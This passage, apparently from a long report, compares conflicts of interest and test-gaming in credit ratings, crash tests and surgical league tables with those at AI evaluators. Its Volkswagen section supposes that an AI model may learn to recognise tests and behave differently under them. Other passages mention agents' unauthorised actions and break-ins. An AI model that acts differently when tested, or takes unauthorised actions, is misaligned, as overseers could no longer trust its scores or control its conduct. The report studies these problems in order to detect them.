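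An issuer can ask several agencies what rating they would give, then pay for and publish only the most favourable. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, show that this biases published ratings even if every agency is honest. As an invented example, suppose that an agency rates a simple security correctly 90% of the time, one step too high 5% of the time and one step too low 5% of the time. A complex security is harder to judge, so the agency gets it right only half the time and errs in each direction a quarter of the time. Its errors average zero in both cases. But if the issuer publishes only the best rating it receives, the average error is:

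| Agencies the issuer asks | Simple security | Complex security |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.10 of a step too high | 0.38 of a step too high |
| 3 | 0.14 of a step too high | 0.56 of a step too high |

For a complex security rated by three agencies, the chance that at least one rating is too high is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. The issuer's choice among raters works the same way as a laboratory's choice among models in private testing on Arena.

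The model also accounts for the timing. Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s, yet Skreta and Veldkamp note that upgrades were more common than downgrades until shortly before the crisis. In their account, shopping for ratings became worthwhile only when securities grew complex enough for agencies to disagree about them. Investors could correct for the bias if they knew how many agencies an issuer had asked, but they cannot see unpublished ratings.

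Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, drop the assumption that agencies are honest. In their model an agency may understate risk to win business, and some investors take ratings at face value. Stripped to its simplest form, inflating a rating pays when

fee gained > chance of discovery × future profit lost

If the fee is $1 million and discovery would cost the agency $20 million in future profit, inflating the rating is profitable whenever the chance of discovery is below 5%. If a new competitor halves that future profit, the threshold rises to 10%. In a boom, few securities default, so the chance of discovery falls as fees grow.

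Competition can make ratings worse. In a 2009 version of the paper, Bolton and colleagues find that two agencies can serve investors worse than a monopoly, because an issuer that dislikes one agency's rating can go to the other. They recommend that issuers pay before the agency proposes a rating, and that the law require every rating to be published. The agency would then keep its fee even if the rating was harsh, and the issuer couldn't hide it. Arena, by contrast, gives laboratories the results of private tests and leaves most of the scores unpublished.

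### Designing a security to fit the model

Issuers can also design a security to fit the agency's model. The securities at the centre of the 2008 crisis included collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are pools of loans or bonds whose income the issuer divides into slices called tranches. Holders of the top tranche are paid first and those of the bottom tranche take the first losses, so even a pool of mediocre loans can support a large AAA tranche. If losses above 30% are rare enough under the agency's model to ignore at the AAA standard, the top 70% of the pool can be rated AAA. The issuer will want to sell all of that 70% as AAA debt, because it pays the least interest on debt with that rating.

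The banks that designed CDOs had free access to the rating agencies' software, according to Griffin and Tang's 2009 draft of *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, so they often knew the probable result before they asked for a rating. A bank could keep adjusting a deal until it just passed. If the agency's model underrated the risk of one kind of loan, the bank could fill the pool with that kind. A model that is accurate on average for randomly chosen pools can therefore be badly wrong about pools chosen to exploit its errors. Public safety tests for AI models have the same weakness, because developers can adjust a model until it passes.

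In the published version (2012), Griffin and Tang compared the AAA tranches of 916 CDOs with the sizes implied by a leading agency's own model. The agency had often made the tranches larger than its model implied. In the draft's figures, 84% of the adjustments were upward, and the average adjustment gave AAA status to another 12% of the deal. The largest adjustments went to the deals with the lowest AAA shares under the model. In the bottom fifth, the agency added 26.8 percentage points to an average modeled share of 42.6%, while in the top fifth it added almost nothing.

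Griffin and Tang found that good reasons for an agency to overrule its model, such as a skilled manager or insurance against losses, did not account for the adjustments. Deals with larger adjustments also suffered worse downgrades later, which is hard to explain if analysts were adding useful knowledge. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default-rate standard for AA. After accounting for both the adjustments and the looser standard, the average AAA tranche had only enough protection beneath it for a BBB rating, the lowest investment grade.

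These results cover one agency and can't show what its analysts were thinking, but they are the strongest evidence here that ratings were too high by the agency's own standards at the time, and not only in hindsight. Benmelech and Dlugosz looked for shopping more directly. According to Ichimura's (2009) summary of their work in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, tranches rated by only one agency, particularly S&P, were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, and their downgrades were more severe. Shopping would produce this pattern if issuers left out less generous agencies, though tranches with one rating may have differed in other ways.

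### The downgrades of top-rated mortgage securities

In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to 9,029 mortgage securities, more than 30 every working day. They were worth $869 billion, and 83% of them later lost that rating, according to figures Phil Angelides, chairman of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, gave at a June 2010 hearing (HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*). The commission, which Congress had set up, called the three credit rating agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown" and concluded that the crisis could not have happened without them. It blamed faulty computer models, pressure from the firms that paid for ratings, the pursuit of market share, too few staff and weak public oversight.

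Eric Kolchinsky, who had run the Moody's unit that rated CDOs backed by subprime mortgages, told the commission that he had managed to refuse only one particularly questionable deal in that job. The banker went to another agency and still got the two AAA ratings he wanted. But in 2000, when Kolchinsky advised against rating a deal backed by telecom loans, his managers praised him, although Moody's lost the fee. Issuers paid Moody's in both periods, so the issuer-pays model can't fully explain the change. Mark Froeba, another former executive, dated the change to about 2000, when Moody's became a separate public company and its managers began to receive stock options.

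In Moody's defence, its chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, told the commission that hardly anyone had fully foreseen how badly the housing market would deteriorate. Warren Buffett, whose company Berkshire Hathaway was Moody's largest shareholder, agreed that the whole American public had made the same mistake. Even an honest agency would have had to downgrade many securities after such a crash, but a bad forecast of house prices does not explain why an agency rated more CDO debt AAA than its own model allowed.

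### Whether reputation keeps raters honest

The traditional defence of issuer-pays is that if an agency became known for generosity, its ratings would be worthless. Thomas McGuire, then an executive vice president of Moody's, said in 1995 that the agency's main motive was "preserving our track record". (But he also explained, in a remark that Skreta and Veldkamp quote, that a bank unhappy with Moody's could "try its luck with a competitor".) Becker and Milbourn cite a study of Moody's and S&P from 1997 to 2002 in which concern for reputation outweighed any conflict of interest.

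Becker and Milbourn tested what happened to that discipline when Fitch, long a much smaller agency, challenged the two leaders, Moody's and S&P. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. In industries where Fitch gained more share, ratings from Moody's and S&P moved closer to AAA and explained less of the interest that investors demanded.

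S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one of the paper's estimates, where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. Where Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

Becker and Milbourn conclude that competition from Fitch reduced the future profits that a good reputation would bring. They found that companies' accounts predicted default as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest as in others, which suggests that default was not inherently harder to predict there. They also used Fitch's 1995 share to predict its later growth, so that later events in an industry could not be driving the result. Ratings shopping is an unlikely explanation too, since Moody's and S&P rate essentially all public corporate bonds in the United States, whether or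 not the issuer pays. However, a later reexamination, *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), controlled differently for unobserved differences between industries and found no link between Fitch's share and inflated ratings. The damage from competition is therefore less certain for ordinary corporate bonds than for CDOs.

The four years in which Moody's charged issuers and S&P still charged investors provide a more direct test of whether who pays affects ratings. Jiang and colleagues (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, and the difference disappeared after S&P began charging issuers too. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that promised higher fees or had lower credit quality, where one would expect the conflict of interest to be greatest.

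But higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became relatively more accurate and timely in predicting default once issuers paid them. One plausible reason is that paying issuers also supply private information. Such information probably matters most for weaker companies, so it could explain part of the pattern Jiang and colleagues found. The two studies suggest that payment by issuers can give an agency both better information and a motive to be generous.

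Charging investors instead of issuers does not remove the problem. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes evidence that investor-paid ratings lean toward the positions the agency's clients already hold, though less so when a company's investors are sophisticated. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that having investors commission ratings would cure the bias from issuers shopping for favorable ratings, but might leave too few people willing to pay for any rating. Lucas (2023) argues in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* that removing the motive to inflate ratings would not by itself make them accurate.

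### What the reforms changed

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required American regulators to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and created an SEC office to inspect the agencies. The Senate had voted for a board that would assign an agency to each complex security, which would have ended issuers' shopping for ratings. The final law replaced the board with a study, and the SEC never set up a board. Banker & Tradesman reported in 2011 that the law had done little about the conflict of interest in the issuer-pays model. A Senate subcommittee wanted the SEC to go further and rank the agencies by the accuracy of their ratings.

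Lawsuits did more to make inflated ratings costly for the agencies. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 and Moody's about $864 million in 2017 to settle federal and state claims over their pre-crisis ratings. Moody's payment came a decade after the crisis began and was well under half of its 2007 revenue. Smaller agencies have since taken a substantial share of the market for rating mortgage securities. But issuers still pay for most ratings, and if Bolton and colleagues are right, more competitors also give issuers more places to shop for a favorable one.

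### Who pays AI evaluators

AI evaluators have a wider mix of paymasters than rating agencies do:

| Evaluator | Main income | Ties to companies it ranks | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Investors; sales of evaluations | Laboratories are customers | Voters judge unnamed models; written rules apply to every laboratory |
| Artificial Analysis | Investors; subscriptions; custom tests | AI companies are customers; some give early access | Published methods; partly private tests; some anonymous testing |
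| Epoch AI | Mostly grants; some commissioned work | OpenAI and Google DeepMind have funded projects | Nonprofit status; published methods |
| Gray Swan | Sales of testing and security | AI companies are customers; a founder joined OpenAI's board | Private test items; unnamed models in contests |
| FAR.AI | Mostly grants | OpenAI has used it as an outside tester | Nonprofit status; identical conditions for each model |

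Arena most resembles a rating agency, because it earns money from the laboratories it ranks. Voters decide which model wins each battle, so Arena cannot simply sell a higher score. But it decides how often a model appears, which votes to discard and how many variants a laboratory may test. The problems Griffin and Tang found in credit ratings lay in this kind of discretion around a formula.

Arena also shares an investor with some of the companies whose models it ranks. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that co-led Arena's first funding round in 2025, has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Mistral. Moody's had a similar tie to companies it rated. Berkshire Hathaway and another shareholder together owned about 23.5% of Moody's, and Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015) found in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* that Moody's rated bonds from companies in which the two had important stakes more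 favourably than S&P did. This is not evidence of bias at Arena, but it is a good reason for any leaderboard to disclose its investors' other holdings.

The founders of Artificial Analysis have said that no company can pay for a place in its public tables, and that the firm's income comes from subscriptions and private tests. They also test some models through accounts that hide their identity, so that a company can't serve them a better version than its customers get. This helps protect against another Llama 4 affair, but Artificial Analysis still depends on laboratories for access. xAI gave it Grok 4 before the launch, and a laboratory could withhold early access from an evaluator whose results it disliked.

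A nonprofit evaluator can also run into trouble over its funding, as Epoch AI did. In November 2024 it introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, without disclosing that OpenAI had paid for it. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch named its funder only after that announcement. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known of OpenAI's role. Epoch said that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure, that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch should have insisted on more openness.

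Epoch then arranged to withhold from OpenAI the solutions to 50 problems. A held-out set of that size can expose only crude cheating. If a model solves about a quarter of the problems, its score on 250 problems that OpenAI has seen would have to be about 13 points higher than its score on the other 50 before chance became an unlikely explanation. Epoch gave a better sign of its independence in April 2025, when it tested the released o3 and published a score of about 10%, a result its client would not have liked. OpenAI's higher figure had come from a different version with more computing power, so the gap does not prove that anyone cheated.

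Gray Swan sells security to the kind of company whose models it tests. Zico Kolter, one of its founders, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and went on to chair the committee that oversees the safety of its releases. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra had the best result in Gray Swan's contest of November 2026. Contestants attacked models without knowing their names, which makes favouritism difficult, and the result may be correct. Readers should still be able to see the connection between Gray Swan and OpenAI beside the ranking.

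FAR.AI has less to gain from pleasing laboratories because it gets most of its money from grants, but grants can also tie an evaluator to a laboratory. Both FAR.AI and Epoch have received money from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Even evaluators that refuse laboratories' money usually need something else from them. METR, which investigated the Claude break-ins, does not take payment from laboratories for its evaluations but has accepted free access and computing credits.

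### Where the comparison fails

Some of the differences favour AI evaluators. No large body of law bases permission to sell on a leaderboard rank, so a wrong rank does less damage than a wrong AAA rating did. That could change if governments bought only models that met FAR.AI's minimum standard, as FAR.AI suggests. An official who wanted a particular model would then have a reason to hope for a lenient test.

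Evaluators can also test most released models without the laboratory's consent, much as Moody's and S&P rate corporate bonds that nobody has paid them to rate. This limits ratings shopping, because a laboratory cannot suppress a bad result by declining to pay for it. It can still choose which result to advertise, but when Grok 4 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index and 33rd on Arena, anyone could look up both rankings. Tests before release are more like CDO ratings, since the evaluator depends on the laboratory for access and the laboratory may be able to keep the result private. Bolton and colleagues' remedy, which is to pay the rater in advance and publish every result, is therefore more necessary for conduct scores based on private tests than for scores of public models.

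The most important difference is that credit ratings are easier to check than conduct scores. A default is a dated event that lenders can recognise, and agencies rate tens of thousands of securities, so anyone can count how many bonds in each grade later defaulted. Suppose an agency gives 1,000 bonds an A and expects 10 of them to default within five years. If 30 do, the agency was either too generous or unlucky with the economy, and comparing its A-rated bonds with a rival's over the same years can help show which. Griffin and Tang, Becker and Milbourn, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission could all judge ratings against what happened afterwards.

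AI conduct scores have no such record. A safety score of 90 does not predict any particular number of incidents, so no number of incidents can prove it wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol could withstand every attack in FAR.AI's tests and still take part in the Hugging Face break-in without contradicting FAR.AI's result. A conduct evaluator that flattered its customers would therefore be less likely to be exposed than a rating agency, and in the inequality above, a low chance of discovery makes inflating scores profitable.

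Credit agencies can wait a long time to learn whether a rating was right, since issuers often obtain one ten or twenty years before a bond matures. AI evaluators could find out within months if they made checkable predictions. An evaluator could predict, for example, that a new model will take unauthorised actions half as often as its predecessor in Arena's records of real agent sessions. The model might be obsolete by the time the result was known, but the evaluator's track record would still help in judging its predictions about the next model. Buyers could then rank AI evaluators by accuracy, as the Senate subcommittee wanted the SEC to do with credit agencies.

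## Crash-test ratings and road deaths

Researchers can check crash-test ratings against road deaths, as they check credit ratings against defaults. They have found that drivers are less likely to die in cars that score well. Car makers have also redesigned their cars to get better ratings, though some at first strengthened only the side that the testers hit.

### How three programmes rate cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a US government agency, crashes new cars from the front and the side, estimates how easily they roll over, and gives them one to five stars. Taxpayers fund the programme. The overall rating is a weighted average, with 5/12 of the weight on front crashes, 4/12 on side crashes and 3/12 on rollovers, so a good result in one area can offset a weak one in another. American law requires a new car's window sticker to show the stars along with the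 price and fuel economy, so even buyers who care mostly about speed will see them. NHTSA doesn't combine the stars with price, fuel economy or acceleration, so these buyers can still ignore them.

Auto insurers provide all the funding for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), according to IIHS's *Procedure for calculating driver death rates by vehicle make and series* (2026). Insurers pay out less when crashes are rarer and milder, so IIHS has little reason to rate cars too generously. It rates cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor on each test, and gives awards to those that do well on all the required tests. IIHS's *2026 Top Safety Picks* lists the requirements for the higher award, Top Safety Pick+, which include good ratings in three crash tests and in a test of automatic braking for pedestrians.

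A car can miss the award because of one shortfall. The Hyundai Palisade got only an acceptable rating in one crash test, and IIHS gave it no award at all until Hyundai changed the rear seat belt buckles. Only Palisades built after November 2025 qualify.

European governments, motoring clubs, consumer groups and insurers back Euro NCAP, Europe's main crash-test programme. Car makers can also sponsor tests of their own models, so Euro NCAP takes some money from the companies it rates, as credit rating agencies do. It has less freedom to rate generously than those agencies had, because its rules specify the tests and the points in detail.

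Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) divides the rating into four stages, each worth up to 100 points. A car must reach a minimum in every stage to earn a given number of stars, and the minimums for two stages will rise until 2028. The BMW iX3, whose scores Autotouring (2026) reports, earned five stars this year:

| Stage | BMW iX3 | Five-star minimum in 2026 | In 2027 | From 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
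| Safe Driving | 73 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Crash Avoidance | 82 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Crash Protection | 86 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Post-Crash Safety | 95 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

With the same scores in 2028, the iX3 would get four stars because it would be 7 points short in Safe Driving. A car can use a surplus in a neighbouring stage to make up a shortfall of at most 5 points, and the iX3 would have only 2 points to spare in Crash Avoidance.

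These minimums matter most for cars with uneven scores. A car that scored 50 in Safe Driving and 95 in everything else would have a weighted average of 86, ahead of the iX3's 83.5, but it would get two stars under the 2028 minimums. Euro NCAP uses the weighted average only to choose the best cars of the year.

Strong results can still offset weak ones within a stage. The iX3 earned only 17% of the points for protecting the pelvis of a pedestrian or cyclist, but other parts of Crash Protection made up for it. To limit such cases, Euro NCAP also gives a car at most four stars if any part of a crash dummy's body is rated red, the worst colour. For pedestrians and cyclists, this rule applies only if every point tested for that body region is red, and the iX3 presumably had at least one that was not.

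Euro NCAP also tries to stop makers from earning points with safety features that drivers can't stand. Its testers watch for false alarms and aggressive steering corrections on the road, and it can withhold a car's rating if these are bad enough. Drivers may switch off a system that brakes for shadows, which has much the same fault as a chatbot that refuses harmless requests.

### Whether better ratings mean fewer deaths

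IIHS researchers have compared driver deaths in cars rated good and cars rated poor on several crash tests. In the institute's original front test, which dates from 1995, 40% of the car's width hits a barrier at 40 mph. The newer "small overlap" test uses the same speed but only 25% of the width. In the side test, a moving barrier shaped like the front of an SUV or pickup hits the driver's side.

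| IIHS test | Crashes studied | Reduction in driver's risk of death, good rating compared with poor |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate overlap, front | Frontal | 46% |
| Side | Driver's side | 70% |
| Small overlap, front | Frontal | 12% |

The side result comes from Teoh and Lund's *IIHS side crash test ratings and occupant death risk in real-world crashes* (2011), and the last from IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). The 12% reduction looks small because it covers all frontal crashes, and small-overlap crashes cause only about a quarter of the serious injuries and deaths in these. If the rating made no difference to the other three quarters, the risk in small-overlap crashes would have to fall by nearly half to produce the 12%.

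Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, divided the number of driver deaths by the number of drivers in police-reported crashes. Because this rate measures the risk of death once a car has crashed, it should not be distorted much if careful people buy better-rated cars and crash less often. But if they also crash at lower speeds, their driving explains part of the lower death risk in those cars.

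The grades between good and poor are less informative. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) reports a clear trend toward lower risk in better-rated vehicles, but the trend was not consistent across all groups of vehicles, and the results were not always statistically significant. Death rates for acceptable and marginal vehicles were not always between those for good and poor ones. If AI models were graded on a 100-point scale, many of the differences in score would probably be meaningless.

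### How car makers responded

Car makers have a commercial reason to want good crash-test ratings, since dealer surveys suggest that good ratings help some models sell (WardsAuto, 2026). No one has produced similar evidence for a high rank on Arena.

By 2012 carmakers had improved their cars so much that nearly all earned a good rating in the original front test. More recent changes are easier to trace to a particular rating. IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* reports that the 2027 Kia Telluride qualifies only if it was built after June 2026, when Kia replaced marginal headlights with good ones. According to IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards*, the Mazda CX-5's rating for avoiding other vehicles rose from poor in 2025 to good after a redesign. Mazda would have redesigned the car eventually anyway, but Hyundai changed its seat belt buckles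 in the middle of a model's life, most likely because it had just done badly in a test.

Better cars have saved many lives, but ratings account for only part of the reduction in deaths. IIHS's *Improved vehicle designs bring down death rates* estimates that 7,700 more drivers would have died in 2012 if vehicles had stayed as they were in 1985. That figure includes the effects of airbags and other equipment that became mandatory, and of changes in the types of vehicle people bought.

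Driver death rates have since risen again, from an average of 28 deaths per million registered vehicle years for 2011 models to 36 for 2017 models and 38 for 2020 models, according to The Truth About Cars' *Size or Speed?*. (A registered vehicle year is one vehicle registered for one year.) The average for 2023 models was 37. Speeding during the pandemic may explain part of the increase. Crash-test ratings can make cars safer, but they have little influence on how people drive, so the roads may not become safer.

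### Strengthening only the driver's side

IIHS introduced the small-overlap test because people were still dying in cars that had a good rating for frontal crashes. Its researchers found that in many of these crashes, the impact had missed the strong beams that absorb most of the force in a wider impact. In the first results, published in August 2012, only three of 11 midsize luxury cars were rated good or acceptable.

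Carmakers began to strengthen their cars, but IIHS was testing only the driver's side. In 2016 it ran the same crash test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that all had good driver's-side ratings. Only one, the Hyundai Tucson, would have earned a good rating. The Toyota RAV4 would have been rated poor, and its structure intruded as much as 13 inches farther into the cabin than on the driver's side.

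The makers had an excuse for favoring the driver's side. IIHS had encouraged them to fix that side first if doing so would get improvements into more cars quickly, and a car on the road always has a driver but not always a front passenger. Their ratings weren't false, since the driver's side was stronger. This was closer to Holmstrom and Milgrom's neglected task than to Goodhart's law, because the makers had put their effort into the side that was being measured. In 2017 IIHS began rating the passenger's side as well, and ten of the first 13 midsize cars were rated good.

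An AI developer that trains a model for one public test of safety may leave the same kind of weakness. Testers can find such gaps by changing the test slightly, in a way that shouldn't matter if the product's safety extends beyond the original test. They only need to keep the next variation secret, not the whole test.

When a rating succeeds and most cars score well, it also becomes less useful to buyers, because it rules out the worst cars but doesn't help much in choosing among the rest. By the mid-2000s nearly every car that NHTSA tested earned four or five stars, and the agency made its programme harder from the 2011 model year. Most cars again earn four or five stars overall. IIHS raises its requirements more often. It tightened the rules for 2026, yet 63 vehicles had qualified by March, up from 48 a year earlier (IIHS, 2026).

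Euro NCAP usually raises its standards every few years, and a rating normally stays valid for six or seven years, according to The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026*. A five-star rating from 2020 therefore reflects different standards from one awarded in 2026. This is a reason to print the date beside any rating, especially for AI safety tests, which become outdated much faster.

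### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen went much further than designing for a test. It built diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test from data such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers in a laboratory. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

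Repeating the laboratory test could not have exposed this. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, commissioned a team at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of diesel cars in ordinary driving, using portable instruments. In 2014 the team reported that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW driven over similar routes mostly stayed within the limit, so the measurement method did not cause the high readings.

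Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update that made little difference. California's regulators kept testing. In September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 diesels, the company admitted using software to cheat emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software. The European Union has since added a road test to its approval of new models.

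Engineers wrote Volkswagen's software to cheat, whereas an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. A similar remedy applies to both: measure the same behaviour in the test and in ordinary use, then compare the results. The university team could do this because a gram of nitrogen oxides is the same on rollers and on a motorway. AI testers would need an equally stable definition of, say, an unauthorised action. The team could also hire cars to test on the road, but AI testers would need to be given access to real sessions.

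### Deaths per registered vehicle

IIHS has also calculated driver death rates by model about every three years since 1989. IIHS's *Driver death rates remain high for small cars, models with powerful engines* (2026) gives rates for 2023 models, based on deaths from 2021 to 2024. The Kia Rio had the highest rate, at 170 deaths per million registered vehicle years, and six models had no driver deaths.

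IIHS divides deaths in the federal database by registrations, then adjusts for the age and sex of the drivers:

adjusted rate = raw rate × (1 + 1.48*P*) / 1.30

Here *P* is the share of women aged 25 to 64 among the drivers who died. This group has a relatively low risk, so a car model is probably more dangerous than its raw rate indicates if most of the drivers who died in it were women of that age. A car model with a raw rate of 50 has an adjusted rate of 61 if *P* is 0.4 and 38 if *P* is zero.

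The IIHS driver death rate does not adjust for speed or miles driven. IIHS suggests that people who work double shifts may buy cheaper cars and drive them farther, which would raise those cars' death rates. It also says that sports and muscle cars are dangerous mainly because of how people drive them. The rate therefore reflects both the car and its usual owners. An incident rate for an AI model would likewise reflect both the model and its users, since a model popular with fraudsters would have a worse record than an identical model with fewer of them.

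IIHS gives a model its own death rate only if it has at least 100,000 registered vehicle years or 20 deaths. By the 3/*n* rule, a model with no deaths in 100,000 vehicle years could still have a true rate as high as about 30 per million, not far below the average of 37. IIHS warns that its figures for whole classes of vehicle are more reliable than those for single models.

IIHS also counts the drivers of other vehicles who die in crashes with each model. A car can be very safe for its owner and dangerous for everyone else:

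| Vehicle | Its own drivers' deaths per million vehicle years | Other drivers' deaths per million vehicle years |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all vehicles | 37 | 53 |
| Very large pickups | 24 | 110 |
| Ford F-150 SuperCrew, two-wheel drive | 7 | 99 |
| Volkswagen Atlas, two-wheel drive | 5 | 94 |
| Volkswagen Atlas, four-wheel drive | 7 | 13 |

The two versions of the Atlas are nearly the same car, so one is unlikely to be seven times as dangerous to others. Differences in where and how people drive them may explain part of the gap, and chance may explain much of the rest. The pickups' figures are more convincing because they are based on far more vehicles. Buyers have an obvious reason to care about the first column but not the second. An AI rating that reported only harm to a model's own users would miss most of what happened in the summer of 2026, when the victims were other organisations.

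### Crash reports without mileage

Since 2021 NHTSA has required named companies to report crashes involving two kinds of technology. Driver-assistance systems steer and control the speed while a human driver supervises. Automated driving systems, such as those in driverless taxis, do all the driving in the conditions they were designed for. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash was serious enough. It has five days to report a death, a hospital visit, an airbag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost $27,874 a day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

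NHTSA publishes the crash reports every month and names the companies, which the new reporting laws for general AI systems do not require. But NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies don't have to disclose how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel. The agency also warns that a carmaker whose cars send it data automatically may report more crashes than one that relies on customers to report them. Better monitoring can therefore make a carmaker look worse, as happened to Anthropic after the break-ins.

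In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged, describing it as "an early-warning mechanism" for safety defects. A few well-described crashes may be enough for that purpose, but a ranking also requires data on miles driven.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, publishes its miles voluntarily. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities:

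| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Waymo made this comparison itself, and some of its choices favour the company. It raised the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%, which is still large. Outsiders can redo the crash counts because Waymo lists which federal reports it used, but they have to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures.

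Tesla began a taxi service in Austin in 2025 and for almost a year blacked out the descriptions of all its taxi crashes as confidential business information. In May 2026 it refiled the reports with the descriptions. According to Electrek (2026), they covered 17 crashes and largely cleared Tesla, since in most of them an inattentive human had run into or sideswiped its car. Withholding the descriptions had needlessly hurt Tesla's reputation.

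The descriptions can also count against a company. In an analyst's newsletter, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) found five crashes in which a remote human operator was driving the Tesla taxi. Tesla had reported its automated system as engaged in all five, and in two of them only the description revealed the remote driver. Someone who scored only the other fields would have blamed the software for a human's mistake and missed that the software had needed human help in at least four of the cases.

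Even with open descriptions, nobody can yet rank Tesla's taxis against Waymo's with much confidence. By Motorhead's count, Tesla's fully driverless taxis had 24 crashes in nearly 2 million miles through September 2026, including one that put someone in hospital. If that was the only injury crash, the injury crash rate was about 0.5 per million miles. But with a single event, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 2.8, which is four times Waymo's. A rate based on all 24 crashes is less uncertain, but it counts minor and serious crashes alike, and many of them may have been someone else's fault.

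Redaction remains a bigger problem for Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, the driver-assistance systems in Tesla customers' own cars. In *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Lambert (2026) calculated that Tesla has filed about 85% of the industry's reports on such systems, nearly 4,000 crashes, and has blacked out 99.9% of the descriptions. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota black out almost none. Lambert accepts that Tesla's systems probably drive more miles than anyone else's, so the 85% does not show that they are worse. Tesla also hides the software version. In October, in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, Lambert (2026) described a fatal crash in which Tesla had confirmed only that one of its systems was on.

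Tesla publishes its own safety statistics, and Elon Musk has used a chart to claim 85% fewer crashes. In a June letter from Senator Markey's office (2026), two US senators objected that Tesla had compared its airbag-deployment crashes with a national figure for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, a broader category. They said it had also compared its fairly new cars with the whole American fleet, and counted a crash only if the system was on within the five seconds before it, rather than 30. Each of these choices makes Tesla look safer. The senators asked NHTSA to collect miles, fleet sizes and the data behind companies' safety claims. Until it does, each company can choose its own denominator and comparison group.

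### What an AI rating could borrow

An AI leaderboard could immediately copy the window sticker by showing a conduct rating beside the capability score. It could set minimums for each kind of conduct almost as easily. It could also tie a rating to a model version and a date, as IIHS does when it limits an award to Hyundai Palisades built after a certain month.

The most useful thing to copy from IIHS may be how it chooses new tests. It studied the crashes that were killing people in cars with good ratings, then built a test for that kind of crash. An AI evaluator could have turned Grok's image scandal into a standard test for every image editor within weeks. Writing tests from incidents requires accurate descriptions of them but no count of users or runs, so it avoids most of the problems of ranking companies by incidents.

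Checking ratings against actual harm is harder to do for AI than for cars. IIHS published its study of the small-overlap test 11 years after introducing the test, and it can combine up to four model years to calculate death rates if a car's design has not changed. AI developers replace models within months, and xAI changed Grok's behaviour overnight by editing its instructions. Heavy use could partly make up for a model's short time in service, since a million agent runs a day would add up to 90 million in three months, enough to measure even quite rare misconduct.

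But somebody would have to publish those numbers. IIHS can calculate death rates without the car makers' help because owners register their cars and the police record fatal crashes. No public register records the use of AI models, and most of the harm agents cause appears only in logs held by the developer or its customer.

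## Surgeons and hospitals ranked by patient deaths

New York State has published death rates for heart bypass surgery since December 1990, first for each hospital and later for each surgeon. Hospitals report every operation as well as every death, whereas AI incident counts don't show how much each system was used. No other ranking based on actual harm has attracted as much research. Researchers agree that deaths fell after the reports began, but disagree about how much the reports contributed and whether surgeons improved their figures by turning away the sickest patients.

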